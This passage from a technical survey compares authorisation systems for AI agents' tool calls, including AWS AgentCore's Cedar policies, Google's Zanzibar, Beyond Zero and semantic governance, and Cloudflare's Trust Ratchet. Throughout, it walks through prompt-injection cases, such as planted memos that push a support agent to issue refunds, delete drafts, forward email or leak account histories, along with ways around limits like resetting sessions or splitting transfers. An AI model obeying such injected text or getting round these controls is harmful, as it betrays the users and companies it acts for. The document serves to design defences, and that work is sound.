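Dogwood loses much of this analysis. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools do not support conditions about earlier calls, so AWS created a separate language. The shop could require its supervisor's approval but could no longer prove properties of the whole set of policies.

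### Turning written rules into policies

AgentCore can draft policies from plain English. A language model writes the Cedar code, a validator checks that the tools and fields exist, and the automated analysis looks for the kinds of errors listed in the table. Any problems they find are used to correct the code. AWS reports that this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no error rate.

Two studies from Stevens Institute of Technology suggest that the error rate could be high, although neither tested Amazon's tool. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gave models 375 written requirements and asked for a Cedar policy for each in one attempt. GPT-6 Astra's policies were valid Cedar in 98% of cases but passed every check on their meaning in only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5's policies were always valid and passed every check in 30.7% of cases.

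In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the request comes from the corporate network. A natural mistake is to write the network exception as a separate permit. Since one matching permit is enough to allow a payment, managers on the network can then also make payments at midnight.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different set of 200 requirements. GPT-6-Luna matched a reference policy in 66% of cases when it wrote the policy directly, and in 89% when it used the paper's system. The system breaks each requirement into small statements for a reviewer to approve, and combines these into a fixed target. The model then revises its policy until a solver proves that it meets the target. Of the 19 finished policies that were still wrong, 17 allowed something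 that the reference policy refused. In every one of these cases, the solver's proof was correct but the approved target was wrong.

*AutoCedar*'s approach is like asking a colleague to write down the intended limit, but it covers every rule. Vatsa and colleagues note that AgentCore checks only general properties, but they have not yet evaluated their own system with human reviewers. The low scores in *RAISE* also call for some caution, because an earlier version of the same process generated the checks, and some failures may come from a different reading of an ambiguous requirement.

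A company whose tools seldom change might do better with a model trained on its own rules, though someone would have to produce the training cases. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on 1,024 verified cases from one fictional organisation. It then wrote correct policies for 243 of 256 new combinations of that organisation's rules (95%), compared with 8% before training.

Many errors start in the written rule. "No more than three transfers per hour" could apply to each customer or to each account. AWS also advises rule writers to specify whether they mean attempts or completed actions. In an AWS example described by InfoQ, transfers are capped at $5,000. If the policy adds up completed transfers, an agent can start three $2,000 transfers at once and all three pass, because none has finished. If the policy adds up requests instead, it refuses the third.

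Dogwood can't express some rules. It can't refuse transfers at weekends, because it has no function for the day of the week. It can block a message that contains a Social Security number, but it can't remove the number. It also can't enforce the shop's limit of $2,000 in refunds a day across all agents, because it counts only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. The shop's own code should therefore choose the identifier, so that injected text can't get the agent to reset its limits.

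### When tools and data change

AgentCore generates its list of valid tools and fields from the tools' definitions, so a correct policy can stop working when a definition changes. For example, if a developer renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order`, the shop's permit no longer matches and the gateway drops the renamed tool from the agent's list. The agent then stops offering refunds, and the log may contain no refusal to explain why.

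If a company instead permits everything and then forbids particular actions, renaming a forbidden tool makes it available, because the old forbid rule no longer applies and the broad permit does. Any new tool is also available as soon as someone adds it.

A change of units is harder to notice. If the refund tool switches from cents to dollars, a policy that allowed 20,000 cents now allows $20,000. The field has the same name and still contains a whole number, so the policy remains valid. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version and a hash of its definition, and revalidating the policies whenever either changes. This would at least prompt someone to look at the refund limit, provided the developer also updated the definition.

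Someone also needs to be responsible for the data in a request. AWS points out that the model can't alter a customer's tier if the tier comes from a signed token, whereas the model writes the tool call's arguments. This is harmless for the refund amount, but another AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the tool call. If an error or an injected instruction leads the model to supply a recent date, a late refund goes through unless the payment system looks up the real date.

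Token claims also need maintenance. The shop's permit relies on a `role` claim, so if the team that runs the login system renames it, every refund fails. If an employee changes jobs, their old role can stay in their token until the token expires.

### Guardrail checks

In June 2026, AWS added checks that can evaluate free text. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. Each check returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with a threshold.

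The threshold is as fixed as the $200 limit, but the score compared with it is an estimate. In an independent trial described in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same violent Japanese phrase four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. Jinno thinks the score was probably fluctuating around the threshold of 0.2. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often the gateway would block the phrase, but they show that the same request can produce different results, which does not happen when a rule compares amounts.

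A guardrail would have little to examine in the refund call, which contains only an order number and an amount. It would be more useful on the support ticket, where it might detect the fake memo before the text reaches the model. If the guardrail missed the memo, the fixed limit would still hold the $500 refund.

Guardrails can also check a tool's output, but only after the tool has run. The gateway can still withhold dangerous text returned by a tool that reads tickets, but it can't stop a refund this way because the money has already been sent.

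Output checks also interfere with streaming, in which a reply appears word by word. When Jinno added one, replies from a model on Amazon's Bedrock service arrived all at once after about ten seconds, and streamed replies from a model on Microsoft's Azure failed. Deleting the policy did not restore streaming. Jinno had to stop enforcing the engine's decisions or attach a different engine.

### Testing and wrongful refusals

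AgentCore lets a customer try a policy on real traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the engine evaluates the new policy on every request, logs the result without enforcing it, and counts the decisions the policy would have changed. For a guardrail, AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks and having people label a sample, to find a threshold that catches attacks without blocking too many ordinary requests.

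If the count stays at zero, the policy would not have disrupted any recent traffic. It might still fail to stop an attack, because recent traffic may not have included one.

The test also evaluates each new policy separately. Suppose the shop logs its two proposed rules for supervisor approval, a permit for refunds up to $1,000 and a forbid for refunds over $200 without approval. The permit will appear to allow every refund between $200 and $1,000, and the forbid will appear to do nothing, because the engine already refuses those refunds. Neither result shows what the two rules will do together. If the permit goes live before the forbid, the agent can refund up to $1,000 without approval in the meantime.

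Adding the approval rule would also end any open sessions that use rules about earlier calls. The next call in such a session returns an error, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history, so a supervisor who had just approved a refund would have to approve it again.

AWS's announcements and policy documentation don't include a rate of wrongful refusals, which would depend heavily on each customer's rules. Some occurred in Jinno's trial, where a guardrail policy covering two model providers passed validation and became active, but the gateway then refused every request to one provider, even harmless ones, because the engine could not evaluate the policy. Splitting the policy in two solved the problem.

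Jinno's error messages named the policy that had blocked the request, which makes a faulty forbid policy easy to find. The shop can switch it to logging only, and the change takes effect within a few seconds. But if the engine refused a request because no permit policy matched, someone has to write a new one, and under pressure from waiting customers they may well make it too broad. Until the policies are fixed, the shop also needs a person who can issue legitimate refunds by hand.

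### Quotas and delay

AWS's *Limitations* lists a maximum of 1,000 policies per engine and 10 KB per policy. The combined limit of 200 KB per resource may be reached first. If 1,000 policies all apply to one gateway, they can average only 200 bytes each, which is less than the short refund permit above uses. Rules about earlier calls are limited to 25 per engine and a time window of at most 24 hours.

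AWS promised in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) that the checks would work "without slowing down" agents, but it gave no figure. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a capacity of thousands of requests per second, but a service with that throughput can still take a long time over each request. The policy documentation gives no delay per decision, and Jinno did not time ordinary decisions either. Customers can measure part of the delay, because the service reports how long it spends on rules about earlier calls.

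### Where to put the enforcement point

AgentCore's gateway is one of the six places for a PEP that Surapani and colleagues compare. Applied to the refund, their comparison looks roughly like this:

| Place | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | The agent may reach the tool by another route |
| Agent's runtime | The task and the steps so far | Works with only one agent framework |
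| Wrapper around the tool | The tool and its arguments | Can't detect the tool's hidden side effects |
| Gateway | Token claims, the tool and the order | May not know the task, or whether untrusted text influenced the call |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network access | Can't judge whether a refund is proper |
| Payment system | The order and the refund itself | Often knows only who holds the credential |

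A PEP nearer the model has more context, and one nearer the resource is harder to bypass, so Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several layers. The shop might keep its $200 limit at the gateway and enforce the 90-day rule in the payment system, which has the real order date. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay at each layer as low or moderate but give no measurements.

*Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, describes a proof of concept in which the agent itself asks for permission. Before using a tool, the agent sends the proposed action to a shared authorisation endpoint, which can return allow, deny, require approval, or mask, which means going ahead with some of the data hidden. In the post's example, a user asks a finance agent to create a purchase order for 70,000. The endpoint requires approval,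 and the agent's workflow creates the order only after a person agrees.

This design handles the supervisor's decision more naturally than Cedar does. It can also cover tools that have no gateway in front of them, because a developer only has to add a step to the agent's workflow. But every developer who builds an agent has to make sure that the workflow enforces the result of the check and, as the blog warns, that no path to the tool bypasses it. With AgentCore, the agent can't skip the check on any call that goes through the gateway.

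As with OAP's hook, the permission check is separate from the action, so the agent could ask about an order for 7,000 and then create one for 70,000. Amazon's gateway avoids this mismatch by checking the same call that it forwards.

The blog's sample rules show how easy it is to misread a policy in any design. Finance analysts may create orders up to 50,000, and the endpoint checks a user's role before it considers approval. If a developer makes the 50,000 limit part of the role check, the endpoint would refuse an analyst's order for 70,000 without considering approval.

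### AuthZEN: a common format for the question

Amazon's gateway and Microsoft's endpoint each have their own way of asking for a decision. A company that uses several such products may need a separate connection between each PEP and its PDP. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group has defined a common format, the Authorization API. For the refund, a PEP could send this to the PDP's evaluation address:

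```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "8841" },
  "context":  { "amount": 500, "ticket": "T-1192" }
}
```

The PDP replies with `{ "decision": true }` or `{ "decision": false }`. Version 1.0 is a final OpenID specification, so vendors can build on it without expecting the basic format to change. The specification also lets a PEP send several questions in one request, which could save time when an agent plans a batch of calls.

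The shop's third answer is again a problem, because the decision can only be true or false. The PDP can add an explanation, such as that a supervisor must approve the refund, but the standard doesn't specify its wording, so a gateway from another vendor might treat the response as a plain refusal.

AuthZEN standardises the authorisation request but not the rules used to decide it. If the shop replaced its PDP with one that didn't use Cedar, it could keep its gateways but would have to rewrite and retest every policy. It would also have to keep names and units consistent across its products. If one gateway sends `amount` in dollars and another sends it in cents, both requests are valid AuthZEN, but a $200 limit will be wrong for one of them.

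## Google's Zanzibar and Beyond Zero: central decisions at large scale

A common format for authorisation requests is of little use if the central service that answers them is slow or often down. The best public evidence that one service can answer for a very large organisation comes from Zanzibar, which predates AI agents and is shared by Google's Calendar, Cloud, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues reported in *Zanzibar* (2019) that it handled millions of authorisation requests a second, answered 95% of them in under 10 milliseconds, and had been available more than 99.999% of the time over three years.

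Each application acts as its own policy enforcement point (PEP), and Zanzibar is the policy decision point (PDP). The application queries Zanzibar to check whether a user has a particular relation to an object, for example whether Dana is a viewer of a document. Zanzibar stores permissions as short records, each linking an object, a relation, and a user or group. Applications can add general rules, for example that every editor is also a viewer, or that a document inherits its folder's viewers. To answer the query about Dana, Zanzibar may have to follow links from the document to its folder, then to the sales team, and then to a regional subgroup that includes her.

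Pang and colleagues put the total at more than 2 trillion records and 10 million queries a second, spread over more than 10,000 servers. In a sample week in December 2018, permission checks alone peaked at 4.2 million a second. The delay for most checks peaked that week at these levels:

| Share of checks | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 ms |
| 95% | 11 ms |
| 99% | 20 ms |
| 99.9% | 93 ms |

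The 11 milliseconds is the week's peak, so it is consistent with a p95 normally below 10. Google measured these delays on its servers, so they exclude the network trip from the application. They also cover only checks that could use permissions about ten seconds old. The median is still far below the 53 milliseconds that Open Agent Passport's hosted service took, but that service also signs each decision.

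The slowest checks matter because a search in Drive may need a hundred checks before it can show any results. If delays are independent, about one in ten such searches will include a check that takes longer than 93 milliseconds.

The availability figure uses a generous definition. A check counts as successful if the answer arrives within five seconds, or fifteen if it needs very recent permissions, and requests from applications that exceed their quota are excluded. By this measure, Zanzibar had less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter, but an agent could wait four seconds for every check without lowering the figure. Pang and colleagues expect an application that gets no answer to deny access, so any downtime would stop people from opening their own files.

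### Copies, caches and precomputed groups

Zanzibar is central in the sense that all the applications rely on one set of permissions, but the server that answers a check is usually nearby. Google keeps a full copy of the data in more than 30 locations. This works because applications check permissions far more often than they change them. In the sample week, changes peaked at 25,000 a second. A change is slow because servers in several American cities have to agree on it and it must then reach all the other copies. Most checks need only the nearest copy, and reading it typically takes half a millisecond.

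Zanzibar also caches recent results. To avoid the stale results that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, it labels each result with the time of the permissions it was based on, and reuses the result only for checks against permissions from the same time. It rounds these times, for example to the nearest one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share a result.

When one Zanzibar server passes a check to another, the second finds the answer in its cache only about 10% of the time. In another 12% of cases, it is already processing an identical check and can reuse the result. This probably saves little time on a typical check, but together the caches keep half a million internal requests a second from concentrating on the servers that hold popular permissions, such as those of a very large group.

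When groups are nested many levels deep, following the whole chain on every check would be slow. For some applications, Zanzibar therefore works out in advance which groups contain which others and keeps the result in an index. A lookup typically takes less than 0.15 milliseconds, but adding or removing a single record can require tens of thousands of updates to the index.

### A permission six seconds out of date

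A nearby copy may be a few seconds behind. Pang and colleagues describe how this could expose new information to someone who has just lost access, which they call the "new enemy" problem. Here is one of their examples, with times added:

- At 10:00:00, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document.
- At 10:00:03, Charlie adds everyone's salaries to the document.
- At 10:00:04, Bob opens it. The copy of the permissions nearest to him dates from 9:59:58.

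If Zanzibar relied on that copy, Bob would still be on the list and would see the salaries. To prevent this, Zanzibar uses a consistency token called a zookie:

1. When Charlie saves his changes, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from the latest permissions and returns a zookie that encodes the time, 10:00:03.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
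3. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the zookie along with its check.
4. Zanzibar may not use permissions older than the zookie. The nearest copy is too old, so Zanzibar fetches newer data from another region, finds that Alice removed Bob, and refuses.

Zanzibar could avoid the problem by always using the latest permissions, but then every check might need a long network trip. With zookies, only checks on recently changed content are likely to need one. About 1% of checks had zookies less than ten seconds old.

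The zookie protects new content, but it doesn't make every revocation immediate. If Charlie had not edited the document, it would still have had an older zookie, and Zanzibar could have let Bob in using the 9:59:58 list. Pang and colleagues accept this because Bob would see only what he was allowed to read before Alice removed him.

That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that pays refunds. If a manager has just lowered the agent's refund limit, a payment under the old limit does new harm. A refund is more like Charlie's edit, which Zanzibar always checks against the latest permissions. A shop that copied the design could treat lookups as reads and refunds as edits, and accept a longer delay on refunds.

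### Beyond Zero: from the application to the action

Zanzibar can check whether Dana may read a document, but not whether she wanted her agent to open it. An agent that holds all of Dana's permissions can open any file she can, including one that an attacker tells it to fetch by planting instructions in a memo. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) calls this problem "ambient authority" and sets out a new security model for Google's internal systems.

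Google's previous model, BeyondCorp, dates from 2014 and is an early form of zero trust. It decides whether a person on a particular device may use an application. Valente and Zalewski argue that this assumes users are humans working at human speed. Beyond Zero instead decides whether to allow each action on each resource, whether the request comes through a web page, an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

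The decision has two layers. Fixed rules form what Valente and Zalewski call the "floor", a baseline that applies to everyone. Above it, an AI reasoning engine, the "ceiling", looks at behaviour and adds obstacles when an action is unusual or risky. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), Google's announcement of the model, explains that the company avoided a fully dynamic design because such designs can be hard to verify.

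To keep decisions fast, Beyond Zero does as much of the reasoning as it can beforehand. AI processes personnel records, project data and documents, and turns them into attributes that a rule can test:

| Attribute about | Example |
|---|---|
| The person or agent | Works in sales; the agent's controlling human is Dana |
| The data | Highly Confidential; contains user data |
| The work | Current assignment needs data on customers A, B and C only |

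When a request arrives, a rule can compare these attributes without waiting for a model to read the document or the organisation chart. This fast path can block an action before it happens, for example when a support worker tries to open a VIP customer's records.

On the slow path, models analyse a longer history of actions, drawing on server logs, signals from people's devices, and agents' prompts, plans and tool calls. They might detect that someone has opened 500% more files than their colleagues. Valente and Zalewski expect these investigations to take minutes. The results become new attributes, which the fast path can use the next time that person or agent acts.

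In one of Google's examples, a system administrator looks up answers to basic questions about a system they should know well. The slow path flags this as a sign of risk. When the administrator then attempts a rapid series of high-risk operations, the fast path combines that sign with the type of operation, stops the operation, and requires the administrator to touch a security key. The touch requirement helps if a remote attacker has only the administrator's password.

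A demand like this is a challenge, which collects more information before the system decides. Other challenges require the person to explain why they need a file, get a manager's approval, or take a selfie to prove they are at their computer. A containment lasts longer and withdraws some or all of a person's access. In some cases only the security team can restore it, perhaps after interviewing the person and their manager.

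### SalesGenie, from request to containment

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the whole process with a fictional agent, SalesGenie, which is authorised to read sales reports:

1. A salesperson gives SalesGenie a task, and it tries to query a strategic planning document in Google Drive.
2. Under BeyondCorp, the request would succeed. The salesperson and the agent both have valid certificates, and both may read sales reports.
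3. Beyond Zero looks up the salesperson's attributes. They work only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. Their risk score has risen because they recently tried to open other material unrelated to their work.
4. It looks up the document's attributes. The document is Highly Confidential, and normally only the Strategy and Finance teams use it.
5. A policy requires a valid work assignment for Highly Confidential data. The salesperson has none, so the system issues two challenges. They must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
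6. Meanwhile, a slower analysis examines their recent activity. It may find that they have also been trying to copy data out of the company.
7. If they fail the challenges and the analysis supports the suspicion, the system contains them.

The policy in step 5 is an ordinary fixed rule. AI helped produce the attributes, but no model had to judge SalesGenie's intentions before the system interrupted the request. An investigator can therefore audit the decision fairly easily by looking up the rule and the values it used. If the decision was wrong, the fault is probably in one of the attributes. For example, the salesperson might have joined a strategy project that morning, before anyone updated the project database.

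Containment is harder to justify from the example. If an injected memo had sent SalesGenie to the document, an honest salesperson would answer that they never asked for it. This should stop the agent, but the salesperson would also fail the challenge, which in the example counts towards containing them. Valente and Zalewski don't explain how the system would tell a deceived user from a dishonest one. An attacker might plant such memos to get employees locked out. Completing a challenge can weaken a containment, but Valente and Zalewski expect the system to impose the vast majority of containments without human review.

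The slow path may also be too late. In the 2025 Drift theft, the thief exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. A five-minute investigation could limit what such a thief does next, but something on the fast path would have to stop the export.

### What Google has shown

Valente and Zalewski publish no figures for delay, errors or false alarms. Adkins and Ramamoorthy say that "early internal prototypes and deployments" have improved the detection of access abuse and the protection of intellectual property, but don't say by how much. They promise further papers with data on the implementation.

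It is also unclear how much of the system exists. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news report on the paper, quotes Valente as saying Google had been well ahead of others in authorising every action continuously. It also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and says Google has not built all the components. Both could be right if Google has long checked individual actions but is still building the reasoning engine.

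The paper's figures for scale are hard to compare. The abstract describes a system that mediates "thousands" of decisions a second, while the problem section describes a need to authorise "tens of millions" of machine actions a second. The larger figure is the demand on Google's older infrastructure, so perhaps the smaller one counts only the cases that need the new engine. Zanzibar was already handling millions of checks a second in 2018, but those checks were much simpler.

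The number of false alarms depends on the decision rate. Suppose the system wrongly challenges one action in a million. At 1,000 decisions a second, that is about 86 wrongful challenges a day, which a large company could probably tolerate. At 10 million a second, it is 864,000 a day. Without a measured decision rate, nobody outside Google can tell which figure is closer.

Most companies would also find the design difficult to copy, because it requires accurate data on who is working on what and staff to deal with mistaken challenges. Narraway advises them, "You aren't Google and don't try to be." A company that keeps its records with an outside provider can check each action only if the provider consults the company's PDP. Valente and Zalewski ask software vendors to support this, and a common format such as AuthZEN would make it easier.

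### Do fixed rules make up for a wrong guess?

InfoQ reports that the reaction on Hacker News was largely sceptical. One commenter called non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". Other practitioners objected that a probabilistic decision is harder to predict, test and audit than a fixed boundary. If the engine refuses a request on Monday and allows the same request on Tuesday, an auditor has to work out whether the circumstances changed or only the model's output.

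Intent is especially hard to infer. A person who suddenly reads files outside their normal work may be a spy, or may be covering for a sick colleague. An attacker can also shape the evidence. Beyond Zero uses an agent's prompts and plans to judge whether an action matches what the user wanted, but a model that has read a memo containing injected instructions may write a plan that presents data theft as routine work. An attacker who knows the victim's job can also take only documents that the victim would normally read.

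Surapani and colleagues suggest recording where each piece of content came from and checking only whether the content that prompted an action was allowed to trigger it. Text in a retrieved document would not be allowed to trigger actions, however reasonable it sounded. The system then doesn't have to guess what the user wanted, but it can be hard to establish which of the many texts in a model's input led to a particular call.

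Beyond Zero's main safeguard against its engine's bad guesses is that the fixed rules still apply. If a rule bars contractors from payroll data, an attacker who gets the engine to classify a contractor's request as harmless still can't reach that data. As long as the engine can only add obstacles, its mistakes may delay and annoy people, but they don't give anyone access that the rules would refuse.

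This is a good argument for the design as first described, but Valente and Zalewski also want the engine to remove obstacles. They suggest it could skip the security key when the same person appears at the usual time and place. They also describe an "access bubble" that grows and shrinks with a person's needs. Once the engine can waive a check, a mistake can let an attacker in. A company could limit this risk by listing the challenges the engine may never waive.

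The fixed rules also depend on attributes that AI produces. The rule that stopped SalesGenie applies only to documents labelled Highly Confidential. If the AI wrongly labels the planning document as ordinary, the rule will miss it every time.

An attribute can also be correct when the AI computes it and wrong a minute later. Suppose Charlie pastes the salaries into a document that the AI labelled as ordinary the night before. Anyone who may read ordinary documents can see the salaries until the AI processes the new version. This is very similar to the new enemy problem, except that the label is out of date instead of the access list. The system could adapt Zanzibar's solution by storing, with each label, the version of the document it describes. If the document has changed since, the system could treat it as confidential until the AI labels the new version. Valente and Zalewski say that attributes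 must be accurate and quickly available, but they don't say how often Google updates them.

### A language model as the policy decision point

Google also sells a service, called semantic governance, that takes the opposite approach and has a language model judge proposed tool calls as they arise. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that it was available as a preview. According to Google Cloud, its gateway intercepts the model's response before the agent receives it. The gateway passes any tool calls to a policy engine, along with the conversation and the company's rules in plain English. A model in the engine then checks whether each call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If a call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message.

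Pogorelec recounts Google's example of a finance agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to its own email addresses. The engine allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. Later, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in one folder, and the agent's model proposes to do so. No rule mentions deletion, but the engine blocks the call because the user didn't ask for it.

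A fixed rule could have stopped that deletion only if someone had thought to write it, and nobody can list every harmful action in advance. A judge that checks each action against the user's request has an advantage here, but the advantage depends on how specific the request was. In another of Google's examples, a user named Jordan tells an agent to read the new emails each morning and "process what you can". An incoming email then contains an instruction to forward every message to an attacker. A judge would probably refuse that because forwarding email to a stranger is suspicious, but Jordan's request would give it little reason to refuse something more ordinary, such as accepting a meeting or paying a small invoice.

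The judge also reads the conversation, so any attacker's text in it could sway the verdict. Open Agent Passport avoids this risk by withholding the conversation from its PDP, but a judge needs the conversation to assess intent. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts "may vary" and recommends using the service alongside other controls. She also tells customers to put any fact a policy needs, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions.

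Some of Google's sample rules, such as one that refuses refunds above $75, don't need a language model. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample log entry for an approved refund in which the judge used 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input. The entry also contains a one-sentence rationale, which is convenient for a reviewer. But the model generates that rationale, so it is weaker evidence of why the request passed than a record of which rule matched.

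The service can't evaluate streamed responses. It also gives no verdict on a call if the customer's configuration omits the web path that the agent uses to reach its model, because the gateway doesn't send the call to the judge. In Google's sample configuration, the gateway blocks requests when it can't reach the policy engine. Google doesn't publish a typical delay, but customers can trace how long each request takes.

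### Rules and a model on the same decisions

A fair comparison between a language model and fixed rules has to give them the same information. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three deciders this way. One used formal logic rules, from which a solver derives each decision. Another used hand-written Python heuristics with conditions and exceptions. The third was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which received the policy as written instructions.

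Ravindran and Deochake first turned the evidence about each tool into structured facts, such as that it can access the network or that it read database records, and added facts about what the current task permitted. So none of the three deciders had to interpret a conversation. Each had to allow or block 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps.

All three deciders got all 20 cases right. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the catalogue together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that each decider carried out the intended policy. The sample is also small. Even with 20 independently written scenarios, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

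The model's score depended heavily on its instructions. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules and the list of risky combinations but kept the facts, it got 15 of 20 scenarios right, blocking four legitimate ones and allowing one that it should have blocked. Someone therefore still had to write a detailed policy for the model to apply.

The deciders did worse when they had to judge whether a tool was safe to admit at all. Ravindran and Deochake used 16 tools, half of them malicious, and tried increasing amounts of evidence. With descriptions, system calls and observed behaviour, all three deciders got 14 of 16 right. Adding an analysis of the source code made the results worse:

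| Decider, with source code analysis | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Heuristics | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Language model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

One of the harmless tools controlled a computer's terminal. The analysis showed that it could run programs and capture the screen, which is normal for such a tool but looks dangerous. Beyond Zero could have the same problem, because the more data it has about a person, the more innocent details might look like signs of risk.

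The language model used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per decision. If it judged every call separately, a task with 200 tool calls would need about 550,000 input tokens and 117,000 output tokens for authorisation alone. Decisions made by logic rules or heuristics use no tokens.

Ravindran and Deochake give no delays in milliseconds, saying only that the logic solver's time was "negligible" compared with the language model's and the time needed to gather the facts. Model calls in Kodathala's tests of aiAuthZ took at least 1.1 seconds, and at that speed 200 decisions in a row would add 220 seconds. This estimate is rough because the models and prompts were different, but it helps explain why Beyond Zero tries to do its inference before the request arrives.

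The multi-step scenarios were the hardest part of the policy to replace. In one workflow, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both actions, but together they could send private data to an outside service. The logic rules block the update because a sensitive read came before it and no exception applies. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations from the heuristic version, it still got all the single-call scenarios right but allowed four multi-step workflows that it should have blocked.

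## Cloudflare's Agent Access Model: decisions that depend on earlier actions

The online shop could suffer the same kind of leak as Ravindran and Deochake's GitHub workflow, in which each action is permitted on its own. The shop's support agent needs a confidential file of account histories to settle some tickets, and it has to email customers, who are outside the company. If an injected instruction gets the agent to read the file and email it to an attacker, a policy decision point (PDP) that judges each call alone will allow both actions.

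Small payments can add up in a similar way. Fifty $150 refunds would each stay under the shop's limit but cost it $7,500 in total. *Before the Tool Call* compares this to structuring, in which criminals split a large sum into amounts too small to trigger a bank's checks. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and listed limits on combined actions among the field's main unresolved gaps.

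A running total would stop the refunds. To stop the email, the PDP also needs a record of where content came from, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, which would show that the message could contain the file's contents. A record of who delegated authority to whom wouldn't help, since the shop authorised the agent to do both things.

### Permissions that shrink during a task

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, published in August 2026, addresses the email problem by taking away the agent's ability to send the email once it has read the file. In it, Silverlock treats each run of an agent on one task as a unit. All the work in that run shares one set of permissions, which can shrink but never grow.

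The permissions start from a task template, which someone writes once for each kind of task. When a run begins, the system compares the template with the authority of the person who started the run and of the agent service, then applies any rules from the data's owners. The agent gets only what all of them allow, which Silverlock calls the capability ceiling. If the template names three tables but Dana may read only two of them, a run on her behalf gets only those two.

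An identity service then issues a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task, and expires no later than the task ends. The credential is a key-bound token. Its key stays with the harness (Silverlock's word for the agent framework) and is never given to the model. Renewing the credential can't raise the ceiling or restore a permission that the run has lost.

Enforcement happens in two places. The harness checks tool calls and their arguments, and network controls restrict the agent's outgoing connections in case it runs a program that bypasses the harness.

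Silverlock calls the mechanism that removes permissions the Trust Ratchet. A policy lists in advance which events trigger it, such as reading a confidential table, and which permissions each event removes. The ratchet uses history much more simply than Google's Beyond Zero does, where a reasoning engine checks past behaviour for signs of risk. An operator can read the policy and test it before any agent runs.

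A run can also begin with reduced permissions. If someone pastes a confidential report into the first prompt, the agent has protected data before it makes any calls, so the system has to classify the starting material too. If it can't, it either starts the run with restricted permissions or doesn't start it.

### The reconciliation agent

Silverlock's worked example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers, and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel. It can also contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions.

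1. The scheduler starts the task, and the system sets a ten-minute ceiling. The ceiling covers the processor's report, the two ledgers, the support desk and one kind of message to the finance channel. The agent has no general ability to send messages or web requests.
2. The agent fetches the report. Policy classifies it as protected, so the harness keeps it from the model while the system removes access to the processor and its support desk. The model then receives the report, and the agent reads the ledgers.
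3. A memo in one ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses because the run lost that permission in step 2. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network controls refuse that too.

A PDP that checked only the template would have allowed the support case, because the original ceiling included the support desk.

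The finance channel stays open, so the agent can't write free text there. A separate program checks the agent's result against a fixed format of status fields and numeric totals, stores it, and gives the agent an identifier to post. This leaves very little room for an account history. The program doesn't check whether the summary is true, so the memo could still lead the agent to report that the ledgers match when they don't. Silverlock designed the ratchet mainly to limit leaks. He warns that data could still get out through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through an output format that is too loose.

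The restriction also seems to interfere with the agent's own job. The agent would normally find an exception by comparing the report with the ledgers, but by then it has lost access to the support desk. Starting a new task alone doesn't help, because a task that receives protected data also starts out restricted. Someone would first have to authorise the release of a less sensitive version of the data to the processor, perhaps just a transaction number.

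### Why the data has to wait

The harness holds back the report in step 2 because an agent may be doing several things at once. If the model received the report immediately, the network controls might still be using the old permissions, and a parallel branch of the run could send the report out before they caught up. Silverlock therefore requires this sequence:

1. A central store records the reduced permissions, one change at a time, so that two branches can't overwrite each other's changes.
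2. Each enforcement point stops using the old permissions and clears its cached decisions.
3. The harness cancels old calls or lets them finish, and the network controls close or recheck open connections.
4. Each enforcement point confirms that it has the new permissions.
5. The harness releases the data once it has every confirmation. If one is late, missing or reports an error, the data stays blocked.

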